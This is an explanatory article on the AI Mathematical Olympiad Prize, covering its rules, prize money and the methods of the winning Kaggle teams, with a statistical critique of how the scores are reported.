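# The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO)

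## What does the prize reward, and what are its rules?

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) is a $10 million fund for artificial intelligence that can solve problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. The London trading firm XTX Markets launched it in November 2023. Half of the money is a grand prize for the first publicly shared AI model to perform at the standard of an IMO gold medal. The other half funds a series of easier contests called progress prizes. Three have run on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions: AIMO 1 in 2024, AIMO 2 in 2024–25 and AIMO 3 in 2025–26. Experts mark written proofs for the grand prize, whereas entrants in the progress prizes submit whole numbers, which a computer compares with an answer key.

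### The olympiad and its gold medal

Countries send teams of six students to the IMO. Each student works alone on six problems, three a day, with four and a half hours each day. Markers, whom the IMO calls coordinators, award up to 7 points per problem for the argument, for a maximum of 42. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who advises the prize, wrote in Jason Rute's thread *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024), on the forum of the proof-checking language Lean, that he would happily give 0 points for a bare answer to a question that asks for a proof, especially if the answer is a small number. Contestants also lose points for gaps in a proof. In an earlier thread on the same forum, David Renshaw's *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (2023), Joseph Myers recalled a 2002 geometry problem that involved the incentre of a triangle, the centre of the circle that touches its three sides from within. A contestant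 could lose a point for failing to explain why the point in question was the incentre and not an excentre, the centre of a similar circle outside the triangle.

The IMO's jury sets the medal boundaries after the marking so that roughly one contestant in twelve gets gold, which means the gold boundary is lower when the paper is hard. It was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and it was 29 again in 2026, as the coding-tool company Cline noted in *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*. Google DeepMind (2024) announced a silver-medal standard for a pair of systems that had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. In 2026 the official graders gave an entry from the chipmaker NVIDIA full credit on four problems and one point on each of the other two, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). Its total of 30 points earned gold but would have earned silver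 in 2025.

### The sponsor and its advisers

The prize's stated purpose is to encourage the open development of AI models that can reason mathematically. XTX Markets divided the fund into a $5 million grand prize and progress prizes of up to $5 million in total (XTX Markets, 2023). The company uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments. It has committed over $250 million in five years to mathematics education and research, and it was the principal sponsor of the IMO in 2019, 2024 and 2025.

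In *About the Prize*, XTX Markets justifies its choice of the IMO by arguing that a gold medal predicts later success. It says that IMO gold medallists are 50 times more likely than a typical Cambridge PhD graduate to win a Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, and that half of all Fields medallists took part in the IMO when young. But a teenager who does well at olympiads usually has other abilities too, and a model trained on olympiad problems may not have them.

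An advisory committee helps design the contests. Opdyke's *Loh Appointed to Advisory Committee of $10M AIMO Prize* lists its first members, whom the firm announced in February 2024: the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, the former US team coach Po-Shen Loh, the AI researcher Dan Roberts and the former IMO president Geoff Smith. XTX Markets' *Updates* lists five more who joined that April: Buzzard, Kaggle's chief executive D. Sculley, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, and the machine-learning researchers Lester Mackey and Peter J. Liu. At the launch, Buzzard believed that the firm itself would decide what counted as partial progress.

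### The conditions for the grand prize

XTX Markets set out three design principles. First, a model must receive the problems in the same format as human contestants and produce solutions that people can read and an expert panel can grade by the usual olympiad criteria. Second, it must reach the gold standard in an AIMO-approved competition. Third, its makers must follow AIMO's public sharing protocol by the time the firm awards the prize, which seems to let a team keep its model private during the contest and release it afterwards.

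So a gold-level score elsewhere does not win the money. AlphaProof, one of DeepMind's two systems from 2024, would not have qualified at any score, because DeepMind had not made it open, as Rute pointed out. An open model must also enter the right contest. AIMO runs independently of the IMO, and a mark from the IMO's own coordinators, such as NVIDIA's 30 points, is not in itself an entry. The entry requirement lets the organisers settle questions that the launch announcement left open, such as how much computing an entrant may use, which Rute raised on the day of the launch. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, NVIDIA's run at the 2026 olympiad took about 4,800 hours of processor time on some of the company's most powerful chips, while a system in AIMO 3 had five hours on one chip.

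Rute also worried in Renshaw's thread that a company might win gold with a proprietary system, leaving everyone else rushing to reproduce it in public for the money. Renshaw thought that sounded like a good outcome. Closed systems did reach gold first. Rute also thought such a large prize might tempt teams to stop sharing partial results, or to combine a hundred specialised models, as he remembered happening in the Netflix Prize for film recommendations. Renshaw replied to the last point that the Netflix teams were competing to beat each other's scores, whereas here everyone was aiming at a fixed mark. Rute largely accepted this, since a team that only has to match good human contestants has less need to gain the final percent. A fixed mark does less to answer the worry about secrecy, and Buzzard said that researchers from DeepMind had told him labs were already holding results back.

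### Written proofs or computer-checked ones

AIMO sets problems in ordinary mathematical prose and asks for proofs in the same form, a choice that was disputed. An older proposal, the IMO Grand Challenge, had asked for what its organisers called "formal-to-formal" work. The AI would receive each problem in Lean's formal language and return a proof in that language, which Lean had to be able to check within ten minutes. No human would have to mark the proofs.

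Buzzard, himself a prominent user of Lean, preferred AIMO's approach. Two of the three problems on the first day of IMO 2023 asked contestants to "determine" a set of objects, and he had never worked out how to state such a question formally. It is hard to specify what counts as an answer. If asked to find all the numbers with a certain property, a program could reply "the numbers with that property", and a proof checker would accept this as true. Miroslav Olšák suggested that a person could check the answer while the computer checked the proof, or that the organisers could list, for each problem, the operations an answer may use. Buzzard replied that one could contort oneself in this way or just ask for a solution in natural language.

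Olšák's own objection was about the marking. Computers can write far longer proofs than any student can in four and a half hours, and IMO rules accept a correct solution of any length. He did not want to check 20 pages of machine-made geometry. Myers, who had discussed the prize with XTX, thought that a length limit would deal with thousand-page proofs and that the organisers could pay coordinators to read the dull ones. Coordinators could also use algebra software, but Myers's examples show why it would not settle every question. The equations for a line that bisects an angle, for instance, do not distinguish the internal bisector from the external one, and a marker may need to see that distinction justified.

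Systems can still use Lean privately as long as they submit a readable proof, and Renshaw believed that formal proof was still the best route to a gold medal. AIMO gave up the certainty of a machine-checked result, which seems a reasonable trade for olympiad solutions because an expert can read them in full. Myers described a case where it would not be reasonable, in which a system writes a thousand-page proof of a major open problem and makes a subtle error once every 500 pages.

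### How the Kaggle contests work

The progress prizes avoid the marking problem by requiring a single whole number as the answer to each problem. A team uploads a program to Kaggle, which runs it on fixed hardware with no internet access and gives it the problems one at a time in random order. There are two hidden sets of 50 problems. Scores on the first set appear on the public leaderboard during the contest, and the private leaderboard, based on the second set, decides the winners.

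In AIMO 2, every answer was a number from 0 to 999, and results outside that range were replaced by their remainder after division by 1,000. *[Kaggle] AI MO* (김, 2024) copies Kaggle's examples, in which 65521 becomes 521 and −900 becomes 100. AIMO 1 used the same range. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, by the contestant Nakago (2026), notes that AIMO 3 raised the upper limit to 99,999. This cut the chance that a blind guess is correct from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand.

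| | AIMO 1 | AIMO 2 | AIMO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | US school contests below olympiad level | National olympiad | Up to IMO level |
| Answers | 0–999 | 0–999 | 0–99,999 |
| Processors | One P100 or two T4 | Four L4 | One H100 (80 GB) |
| Time for 50 problems | 9 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Teams | 1,161 | Over 2,200 | Over 4,000 |

Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* gives the limits for AIMO 1, NVIDIA's *Math Test?* gives those for AIMO 2, and *Model Capability Dominates*, by another contestant, Nitarach (2026), gives those for AIMO 3. Five hours for 50 problems allows six minutes each, compared with ninety for a student at the IMO. The chip's memory also limits the size of the model. Nitarach used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which filled about 75 of the 80 gigabytes before it started on a problem.

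### Why the problems are new and secret

Language models are trained on text that companies collect from the web, where past olympiad problems and their solutions are widely available. If a test problem was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer without solving the problem. Researchers call this contamination, and it inflates scores in ways that are hard to detect from outside. AIMO's organisers therefore commission new problems and keep them secret. AIMO 2 had 110 problems, ten of which the organisers published as samples. Cutting off internet access prevents programs from looking anything up or sending the problems out.

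Public leaderboard scores still reveal something about the 50 problems used to calculate them. A team that keeps every change that raises its public score will gradually fit its system to those problems, so a separate set decides the prizes. Keeping the problems secret also makes them useful for longer. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a further contest, now being built, on whether models reach correct answers by reliable reasoning. Its test set consists of 30 still unpublished problems from the organisers of AIMO 3.

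A program may be able to solve even a new problem by brute force. The organisers of AIMO 2 promised "AI hard" problems, meaning they would need reasoning and not brute force. In one of the ten samples, three airlines fly from an island every 100, 120 and 150 days, and the solver must find the longest run of days without flights that is guaranteed whatever the departure dates (the answer is 79). In Rute's thread, Alex Meiburg objected that a program could try every schedule, and Tao agreed, saying that about seven million calculations would be enough. Meiburg thought most of the other samples needed some mathematical insight first.

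### The prize money

XTX Markets (2024) put $1.048 million into AIMO 1. The top five teams on the private leaderboard would share $253,952 if they met minimum standards. The remaining $794,000 or so was for the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both leaderboards, and would roll over into the next year's pool if no team did. The winner, Team Numina, received $131,072, as ANP reported in *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*.

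AIMO 2 doubled the first prize to $262,144, and each place down to fifth earned half as much as the one above it, ending at $16,384. The rule requiring 47 points on both leaderboards stayed, and a team that met it would win the entire remainder of the fund. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* gives the total for AIMO 3 as $2.2 million. A forum post by Deleted User 968128 (2025), *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, listed about $270,000 for first place and $1,589,248 for 47 points, while Nakago put the 47-point prize at $1.5 million. No team has reached 47 points in any round.

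AIMO has also awarded money for sharing notebooks early. In AIMO 2, this prize went to Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad for a notebook that scored 20 out of 50, after the organisers had vetted it. Such prizes spread good methods while the contest is still open, but they also let entrants compete with copied work. According to Rute, one AIMO 1 entrant submitted the early-sharing notebook unchanged, got lucky, finished in the top five and declined the prize.

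### What "open" means

Openness first matters when a team chooses the model it will build on. AIMO 1 allowed only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and only those released before 23 February 2024, more than five weeks before the contest opened. The cutoff gave all the teams the same starting point and further guarded against contamination, but it also kept them from using the better models that were coming out every few weeks. In AIMO 2 the organisers began to approve newer models case by case, though Rute could find no exact criteria. The top public score, which had been stuck at 10 for weeks, soon jumped to 18, probably because of QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight model released only days earlier.

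Teams may use outside data to build their systems, but in AIMO 2 this data had to be free and publicly available. To collect a prize in AIMO 1, a team had to publish its code, methodology, data and model parameters. By AIMO 3, the organisers also wanted detailed reports on how the winning teams had trained their systems, which the Fields Model Initiative describes as a new condition of taking part.

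These duties cover what the team adds and do not apply to the company that made the base model. A winner of a progress prize could build on either an open-weight model or a fully open one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight. Anyone can download it, run it and train it further, but OpenAI has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it contained a near copy of a contest problem. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open. The institute publishes the parameters, the training data and the training code, so anyone can search the data for the problem. In June 2026 the organisers opened a separate contest with a stricter rule. AIMO Prize's *Big news! We launched a new competition* (2026) announced that entrants had to start from OLMo or one of two other fully open families, SmolLM and Apertus, and that experts would grade their proofs.

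## How did the winning teams solve the problems?

The winners of the first two rounds, and most teams in the third, used the same basic method. A language model attempts each problem several times from scratch, writing and running short programs as it works, and the system submits the most common answer. Researchers call the use of code "tool-integrated reasoning" and the choice of the most common answer "majority voting". Both techniques are older than the prize, and the teams worked mainly on training models to use code well and fitting enough attempts into the time limit.

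### AIMO 1: a small model and 48 attempts

AIMO 1 ran from 1 April to 27 June 2024, according to XTX Markets' *The Progress Prize*. Team Numina won by solving 29 of the 50 private problems. The runner-up solved 22, the next two teams 21 each, and the eight after them 20 each, according to iT邦幫忙's *[Day25]誰說打kaggle比賽一定要訓練模型?* (2024). The runner-up was CMU-MATH, which received $65,536, according to AIhub.

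Numina was a group of AI and mathematics enthusiasts that formed in late 2023 because of the prize. Two specialists from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, joined them for the contest. In one of Hugging Face's example problems, the parabola y = kx² − 2kx + l crosses the line y = 4 at two points 6 apart, and the task is to find the sum of the squares of their distances from the origin. The parabola is symmetrical about the line x = 1, so the points are (−2, 4) and (4, 4), and the answer is 20 + 32 = 52. A good school student can solve this in a minute or two, but language models of the time often failed at such problems.

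The team started from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained heavily on mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The fine-tuning had two stages and took ten hours on eight H100 chips.

In the first stage, the model learned from several hundred thousand problems with step-by-step written solutions. The problems ranged from Chinese high-school exercises to international olympiad problems. Numina took most of them from online exam papers and discussion forums. The team scanned the papers, separated the problems from the solutions, translated them into English and rewrote the solutions in a uniform style.

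The second stage taught the model to use code. Numina picked about 60,000 problems with numerical answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4 solve them by alternating between reasoning and writing Python programs, with the output of each program fed back to it. The team threw out solutions that ended in the wrong answer and repeated the process three times. On MATH, a standard collection of contest problems, the model's accuracy rose from 56.3% after the first stage to 68.2% after the second.

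The team's early contest scores show more clearly how much the code helped. A model with only the first stage of training, voting over 32 attempts, solved at best 8 of the 50 public problems. Numina turned to code after seeing a notebook that another entrant, Abdur Rafae, had shared early. The team first trained the model on solutions that each contained a single program, and the score rose to 16. The score rose much further once the model learned to write a program, read the result and write another.

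During the contest, the winning system handled each problem as follows:

1. It made 48 copies of the problem and let the model write a different solution to each, pausing when the model had finished a block of code.
2. It ran the code and added the output to the solution. If the program crashed, it added the error message, so that the model could correct its mistake.
3. It let the model continue, up to four rounds in all, and dropped any attempt that had stopped making sense, for example one with an unfinished program.
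4. It counted the final answers and submitted the most common one.

Voting helps because wrong attempts usually produce many different answers. If 15 of the 48 attempts reach the correct answer, 52, and the other 33 are spread over twenty different numbers, the system submits 52 even though most attempts failed. Numina tried increasing the number of attempts and rounds of code but found no improvement.

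The chips available in AIMO 1 were old, which influenced many of Numina's choices. The team stored its model's parameters at 8-bit precision, which slightly reduced accuracy but left enough memory to run many attempts at once. Models with 20 billion parameters or more ran too slowly and did not clearly outperform the small one, which had already been trained on so much mathematics. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for right answers, did not significantly improve results either.

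Numina could submit only twice a day, and a score on 50 problems is noisy. They built four test sets from past US contests and from MATH to avoid tuning the system to the public leaderboard, and repeated the tests on the contest problems with five to ten random seeds. AI-MO's *AIMO Progress Prize* (2024), the team's collection on Hugging Face, contains these test sets and the winning model. Most individual entrants don't have access to eight H100 chips, as iT邦幫忙 points out, but some other high-scoring methods needed little or no training.

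### AIMO 2: learning from larger models

By the time of AIMO 2, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight reasoning models, which write long drafts, correct mistakes and try other approaches before answering. DeepSeek's R1 was far too large for the contest's four L4 chips, so the winning team, NVIDIA's NemoSkills, used R1 and Alibaba's smaller QwQ-32B to solve a huge number of problems, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate the solutions. NemoSkills solved 34 of the 50 private problems, ahead of imagination-research with 31 and the third-placed team with 30.

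*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built its dataset from problems on the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website where students discuss contest mathematics. A language model extracted 580,000 problems from 620,000 discussions. The team removed multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and questions that made no sense on their own, and then any that closely resembled problems in popular tests. This left 540,000 problems. Almost half had originally asked for proofs, and a model had rewritten them as questions with a definite answer.

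R1 and QwQ-32B generated 5.2 million solutions, and the team kept the 3.2 million that reached the expected answer. For the rewritten proof problems and 90,000 others, the forum posts had no answer to check against, so the team treated the most common answer among the solutions as correct. Some of the training solutions must therefore have wrong answers, although Moshkov and colleagues do not say how many.

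Teaching the model to use code was harder than in 2024. R1 and QwQ-32B did not follow instructions to write programs, probably because their makers had trained them so intensively on one style of solution. NVIDIA instead used LIMO-Qwen-32B, which someone else had trained on only a small number of long solutions and which still followed instructions. It wrote code for about half the problems, but most of the code was poor. Often the code only confirmed a calculation the model had already done in words.

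The team wanted programs that did something a person could not easily do by hand, such as searching through every possible case. They had another model label each block of code as new work or mere checking, and as significant, moderate or trivial. Out of 1.2 million solutions, only 15,000 survived this and some simpler filters. The team then built up the collection in rounds:

- They trained QwQ-32B on the 15,000 solutions, after which it did write code. It produced 700,000 new solutions, and 260,000 of them both used code and got the right answer.
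- They trained an early version of their own 14-billion-parameter model on those 260,000 and had it write more. After a last filtering, they had 1.7 million solutions with code.

The labels for useful code made the results worse from the second round on, so the team dropped them. The team also told the model in each prompt how many programs it could run, from one to eight, and discarded solutions that went over the limit. This taught the model to stay within the limit.

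### GenSelect, and what ran in the contest

NVIDIA's third contribution was GenSelect, short for generative solution selection. The team had noticed that the right answer was often among a model's attempts but lost the vote. With GenSelect, a model receives summaries of up to 16 attempts, compares them in writing and picks the most convincing one. It can therefore choose an answer that only one attempt reached.

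To train for this, the team put together groups of 2 to 16 summaries, each with at least one right and one wrong solution, and asked QwQ-32B to choose. They kept the roughly 565,000 cases in which it chose correctly. In early tests, comparing solutions side by side worked much better than judging each on its own. The gains over majority voting varied. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on recent problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament rose from 70.9% to 72.4%. With the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 15.7% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge, but stayed at 93.3% on a 2024 US contest.

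The winning entry did not use GenSelect, however, because the contest's time limits were too strict. The team did not train the model to select solutions either. (Nitarach mistakenly lists GenSelect as a key innovation of the winning entry.) Most of the solutions with code came too late to train the winning model. The team trained it on 2.2 million of R1's solutions without code, and then briefly on the first 15,000 solutions with code.

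The team then mixed the model from before the code training with the model from after it by averaging their parameters, with a weight of 30% on the earlier model and 70% on the later one. On a test of 256 contest problems, with a vote over 16 attempts at each, the earlier model got 62.9% right, the later one 66.8% and the mixture 69.1%. The mixture also saved time because it ran fewer programs and wrote shorter solutions than the later model.

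Much of the team's work went into saving time. They more than doubled the model's speed, from 210 to 554 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Part of the gain came from lower numerical precision, and the rest came from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The small model proposed three tokens at a time, and all three were right in about 65% of cases.

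The system gave each problem 350 seconds. It saved any unused time and could add up to 210 seconds of it to a later problem. If the first four or five of 16 attempts gave the same answer, it cancelled the rest and moved on.

Towards the end of the contest, NVIDIA had a model that did much better in its own tests, but could not get a high public score with it. Moshkov and colleagues suggest several reasons. The team could submit only once a day, and scores varied so much that it was hard to tell whether a change had helped. The newer models also wrote about 10% more tokens per solution. This had not mattered in the team's own tests, which gave every attempt a fixed number of tokens, but on Kaggle it used up time that the system needed for hard problems. NVIDIA says the public scores disheartened the team in the final days, but the team came first on the private problems.

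Afterwards, NVIDIA published its code, the whole OpenMathReasoning dataset, and finished models in four sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The licence allows commercial use. These models are better than the one that won. On the same Harvard-MIT problems, the finished 14-billion-parameter model got 70.9% right by majority vote, compared with 64.8% for the contest version. The team gave its prize money to NVIDIA's charitable foundation.

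### AIMO 3: OpenAI's model, almost unchanged

By AIMO 3, teams could get a strong model without training one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could already reason at length and write code. It has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token, so it runs fast for its size. By 1 December 2025, an entry had reached 38 points on the leaderboard, as Deleted User 968128 reported at the time.

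Nitarach used the model exactly as OpenAI had released it. The program divided the remaining time equally among the remaining problems and made eight attempts at each in parallel, all with the same instructions. Each attempt could run Python code and continue from the result. If four attempts agreed on an answer greater than 1, the program stopped the others.

Otherwise, it took a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts. Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, so it is low when nearly all of it falls on one token, which indicates confidence. Nitarach gave each attempt a weight of 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1), so an attempt with an entropy of 0.1 had a weight of 6, and one with 0.9 had a weight of 2. *SFT as Behavioral Regularization* (Fidaner, 2026) describes an entry with the same eight attempts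 and confidence-weighted vote, but with a fine-tuned version of the model. According to Nakago, the most common approach in the contest was to sample attempts in parallel and then vote, with or without weights.

This was very hard to improve on. Nitarach ran the same program 21 times and scored between 34 and 42, with an average of 39.3. None of the changes reliably did better. One change was to give the eight attempts different instructions, such as to try small cases first or work backwards from the goal. An equal mix of four such strategies scored 38. Telling the model to start by writing code scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34. Changing the model mattered far more. The average fell to 31 when gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, made the eight attempts.

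Teams that did train the model gained little. A team from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had stronger open-weight models write solutions to difficult problems and fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on about 22,000 of them. *SOTAのさらに先へ* (Yoshihara, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the original on the team's own test of 285 problems after two passes through the data, and also after five. It pulled ahead only after ten passes, scoring 78.6% to the original's 77.9% when answers were chosen by a vote among eight attempts. Nakago, a teammate, says that the datasets available to researchers had been good enough to improve models of around 20 billion parameters, but that improving one of more than 100 billion was very difficult.

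The Sakana team also tried reinforcement learning, which had failed for Numina. The resulting model scored 44 on the public leaderboard, one point more than the fine-tuned version, but it wrote longer solutions. To finish in time, the team would have had to make the model's attempts less varied, so they submitted the fine-tuned version. They also left out GenSelect because its results varied too much, although it had raised scores by up to eight points in their tests. Their final score was 41.5. Half points were possible because the organisers of AIMO 3 ran each submission twice and averaged the scores.

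### Who won AIMO 3, and what did they win?

Nakago argues that the leading entries in AIMO 3 won partly by taking risks with how they used their time. A cautious program divides its time fairly evenly among the problems and scores well on average. A riskier one settles easy problems after a few attempts, spends longer on those of medium difficulty, and accepts an early answer on the hardest ones, even though it may be wrong. Its average is lower, but its best runs score higher, and only the best runs win money. Nakago estimates that if 200 teams submit the risky version, about four will reach 45, which the cautious version has almost no chance of doing. Many teams had copied a public notebook whose scores varied widely, and the leaderboard order changed sharply when the final results came out.

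For this reason, the 46 points that Nitarach gives as the top leaderboard score in April 2026 may not be the winner's final score. Nakago confirms only that the winner finished below 47. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, names Shuhei Kobayakawa as the author of the third-best solution. Štefánik and colleagues report that a DeepSeek model with only 8 billion parameters was among the three highest-ranked models, which is hard to reconcile with what entrants say about gpt-oss-120b. They may be referring only to small models, which have a separate track in their own contest.

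NII also says that AIMO awarded over $2.5 million in 2026, but the main contest cannot have paid out that much. Its fund was $2.2 million, and only about $610,000 of that was available because no one claimed the prize for 47 points. The $2.5 million probably counts all the money on offer, and perhaps side prizes too. Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University won both side prizes that NII mentions, the MathCorpus Prize and the ProofPilot Prize.

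### Comparing the three rounds

Nitarach presents the results of the three rounds as a rising series, from 29 to 34 to 46. This is misleading because the 46 is not a final score and because the organisers made the problems harder each time. If the difficulty had stayed constant, the scores would presumably have risen faster.

The hardware and the permitted models also changed, and both changes favoured the later teams. Numina's chips could barely hold a model of 7 billion parameters. NVIDIA could learn from R1, and the entrants in AIMO 3 had a chip that could hold gpt-oss-120b; neither model had existed at the time of the previous contest. Numina improved by 21 points on its own first attempts largely through its training and its use of code, whereas Nitarach scored 42 with an unmodified OpenAI model, so most of the credit for that score belonged to OpenAI.

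## What do the scores measure?

A score out of 50 depends on the team's model, but also on the chips, the time limit, how the system chooses among its attempts, and luck. In March 2025, AIMO and OpenAI ran a test that gives some idea of how much the model and the computing power matter. They gave the 50 problems from AIMO 2's public leaderboard to o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's closed reasoning model o3.

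### Open entries against o3-preview

The model solved 43 problems at its low computing setting, 46 at medium and 47 at high. Counting its second-ranked answers as well brings the total to 50. Nitarach cites this test to show that commercial models solved all 50 problems with enough computing. That overstates the result, because a Kaggle contestant may submit only one answer per problem.

The organisers also reran the two best open entries on eight H100 chips, which are much faster than the four L4 chips in the contest. Both scored 35, up from 33 and 34. (These scores are for the public problems, so they differ from the private scores that decided AIMO 2.)

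AIMO published the comparison in September 2025 under the headline *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*. OpenAI's o3-preview led the open entries by 8 points at its low setting and 12 at its high one. The figures come from a single moment, so they cannot show whether the gap was shrinking. Cost does not fully explain the gap. Comparing o3-preview's most expensive setting with a program built for Kaggle's limits would be unfair, but o3-preview was well ahead at its low setting too, and much faster chips raised the open entries' scores by only one or two points.

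Better evidence for the headline came later, when the open-weight gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 in Nitarach's runs on the harder problems of AIMO 3. Nitarach concludes that the gap has narrowed, which is plausible, although the study gives no closed model's score on the same problems. The organisers had made a more limited claim in *AIMO Remarks*, a talk at ICML in July 2025. According to its abstract, open models were catching up quickly where researchers agreed on the right benchmarks, and elsewhere open and closed models had similar limitations.

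AIMO's comparison contains a second figure of 47, the number of problems that at least one of the more than 2,000 teams solved. Nobody could have submitted those 47 answers without the answer key, which is needed to pick the right team's answer for each problem, so the figure doesn't show that open models matched o3-preview. With so many teams, some of the answers may also have been correct by chance. If 2,000 teams each guessed a number from 0 to 999 at random, the chance that at least one was right for a given problem would be 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%.

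### When the right answer loses the vote

The same difficulty arises when a single system attempts each problem many times. Researchers use "pass@k" for the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts reaches the right answer. A system would score its pass@k if it always submitted a right answer when its attempts included one. Real systems sometimes submit a different answer, and the points they lose this way are called selection loss.

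Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of its attempts, one particular wrong answer in 40%, and a different wrong answer each time in the remaining 30%. The chance that eight attempts include the right answer is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. A majority vote among the eight, with ties broken at random, is right only about 37% of the time, slightly more often than a single attempt. With 100 attempts the vote is right only about 11% of the time, and with more it is almost always wrong, even though the attempts are nearly certain to include the right answer. Nakago's simulations show the same effect.

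Nitarach reports the AIMO 3 organisers' measurements of how many of the 50 private problems gpt-oss-120b answered correctly at least once in k attempts (pass@k). With 20 attempts per problem, the model got about 45.5 (95% confidence interval 43 to 48), and with 100 it got about 49. Only one problem across the public and private sets remained unsolved. A model that anyone could download could therefore produce enough right answers for the 47-point prize, but no team could reliably pick them out from the wrong ones.

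Nakago calls such problems "easy to guess, hard to verify". Anyone can check proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, but an olympiad answer such as 751 has no comparable test, and checking the argument behind it may be as hard as solving the problem. In AIMO 2's forum thread, Rute suggested that a language model could translate the problem and its guess into Lean, and a theorem prover could then try to prove the guess correct. If the translation was accurate, the system could stop as soon as it had a proof. Rute suspected that the contest's time limits were too strict for this.

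A language model can also look for errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares ways of using gpt-oss-120b to check written proofs, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. On solutions to problems from the Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates, a vote among 16 judgements caught 38.4% of the invalid proofs. A checking system called OSVerify caught 70.4%, and 89.6% after its makers trained one component by reinforcement learning. On a set of research problems, the trained version caught 62.3%. These tests used proofs rather than whole-number answers, but they suggest that teams could recover some of the selection loss if they had time to run a checker.

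A checker can also share the weaknesses of the model it checks. NVIDIA's system at the 2026 olympiad submitted a proof with an error that its checking models had missed, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* attributes this to a blind spot common to model-based checkers. Nakago favours comparing attempts with one another, and describes a method in which a model repeatedly reads several earlier attempts and writes an improved one. The method's developers report that it can approach pass@k given enough rounds.

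### What Nitarach's experiments establish

Nitarach's 21 identical runs are mainly useful for measuring how much a score varies by chance. The standard deviation was 1.7 points. Most of the changes Nitarach tested had only one run each, so a change would have to move the score by three or four points to stand out from noise. For example, lowering the model's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 gave a score of 40, and raising it to 1.2 gave 37. Nitarach concludes that 1.0 is the best setting, but these results are too close to tell. The experiments are stronger evidence against a large benefit from different prompts than against a gain of one point.

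Changing the model had a much clearer effect, since the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged more than eight points less. Giving it 32 attempts instead of eight lowered its score further, to 26, because each attempt had less time.

Nitarach's explanation for why the prompts failed is less well supported than the scores. Voting works best when attempts fail independently. If ρ is the correlation between attempts, meaning how strongly they tend to succeed or fail together, N attempts are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6. Nitarach had hoped that different instructions would make the attempts more independent, then estimated ρ on 19 problems, and every estimate was negative. Nitarach concluded that there was no correlation left to remove.

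However, the study's formula could not have given any other result. It compares the share of pairs of attempts that both succeed with the square of the success rate on the same problem, and it simplifies to −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, it gives −0.143 whether two or six succeed, and the study's estimates match this pattern. They therefore provide no evidence about whether the attempts were independent. Nitarach also estimates that each attempt has a 69% chance of success, assuming all 50 problems are equally hard. If that were true, 20 attempts would almost certainly solve every problem, but the organisers found 45.5 of the 50.

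The study's figure for selection loss is also wrong. It gives the difference between its best score, 42, and the pass@20 of 45.5 as six points, but the difference is 3.5. (The six may come from the average score of 39.3, which is 6.2 points below the pass@20.) Even the corrected figure does not measure selection loss properly, because the 42 comes from the public problems and the 45.5 from the private ones. Nitarach's program also made eight attempts per problem, not 20, so it may never have produced the right answer to some problems. A proper measurement would compare the answers the system submitted with the best it could have submitted from the same attempts at the same problems.

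### How much is luck?

Nitarach describes each submission as a lottery ticket and estimates the chance of scoring 42 or more at 5.6% per run. Nitarach had 42 submissions, so if the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such score would be 1 − 0.944^42, or about 91%. The true figure is probably higher, because Nitarach fitted a bell curve to the scores without allowing for their being whole numbers. Correcting for this gives a chance of about 10% per run, which fits the two scores of 42 among the 21 runs and raises the chance over 42 runs to about 99%.

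A lucky score doesn't make a team's program any better. When Kaggle runs the same program on the private problems, its expected score is still about 39 if those problems are equally hard. Nitarach built on a public notebook with a score of 44 out of 50 in its title, but never scored more than 42 with the resulting program.

The choice of problems also adds uncertainty. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, estimates the margin of error by treating each answer as a toss of a weighted coin. For a program that averages 39.3 out of 50, this gives a standard deviation of about three points. Teams in the same round face the same problems, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable, but a program's public and private scores can easily differ by several points.

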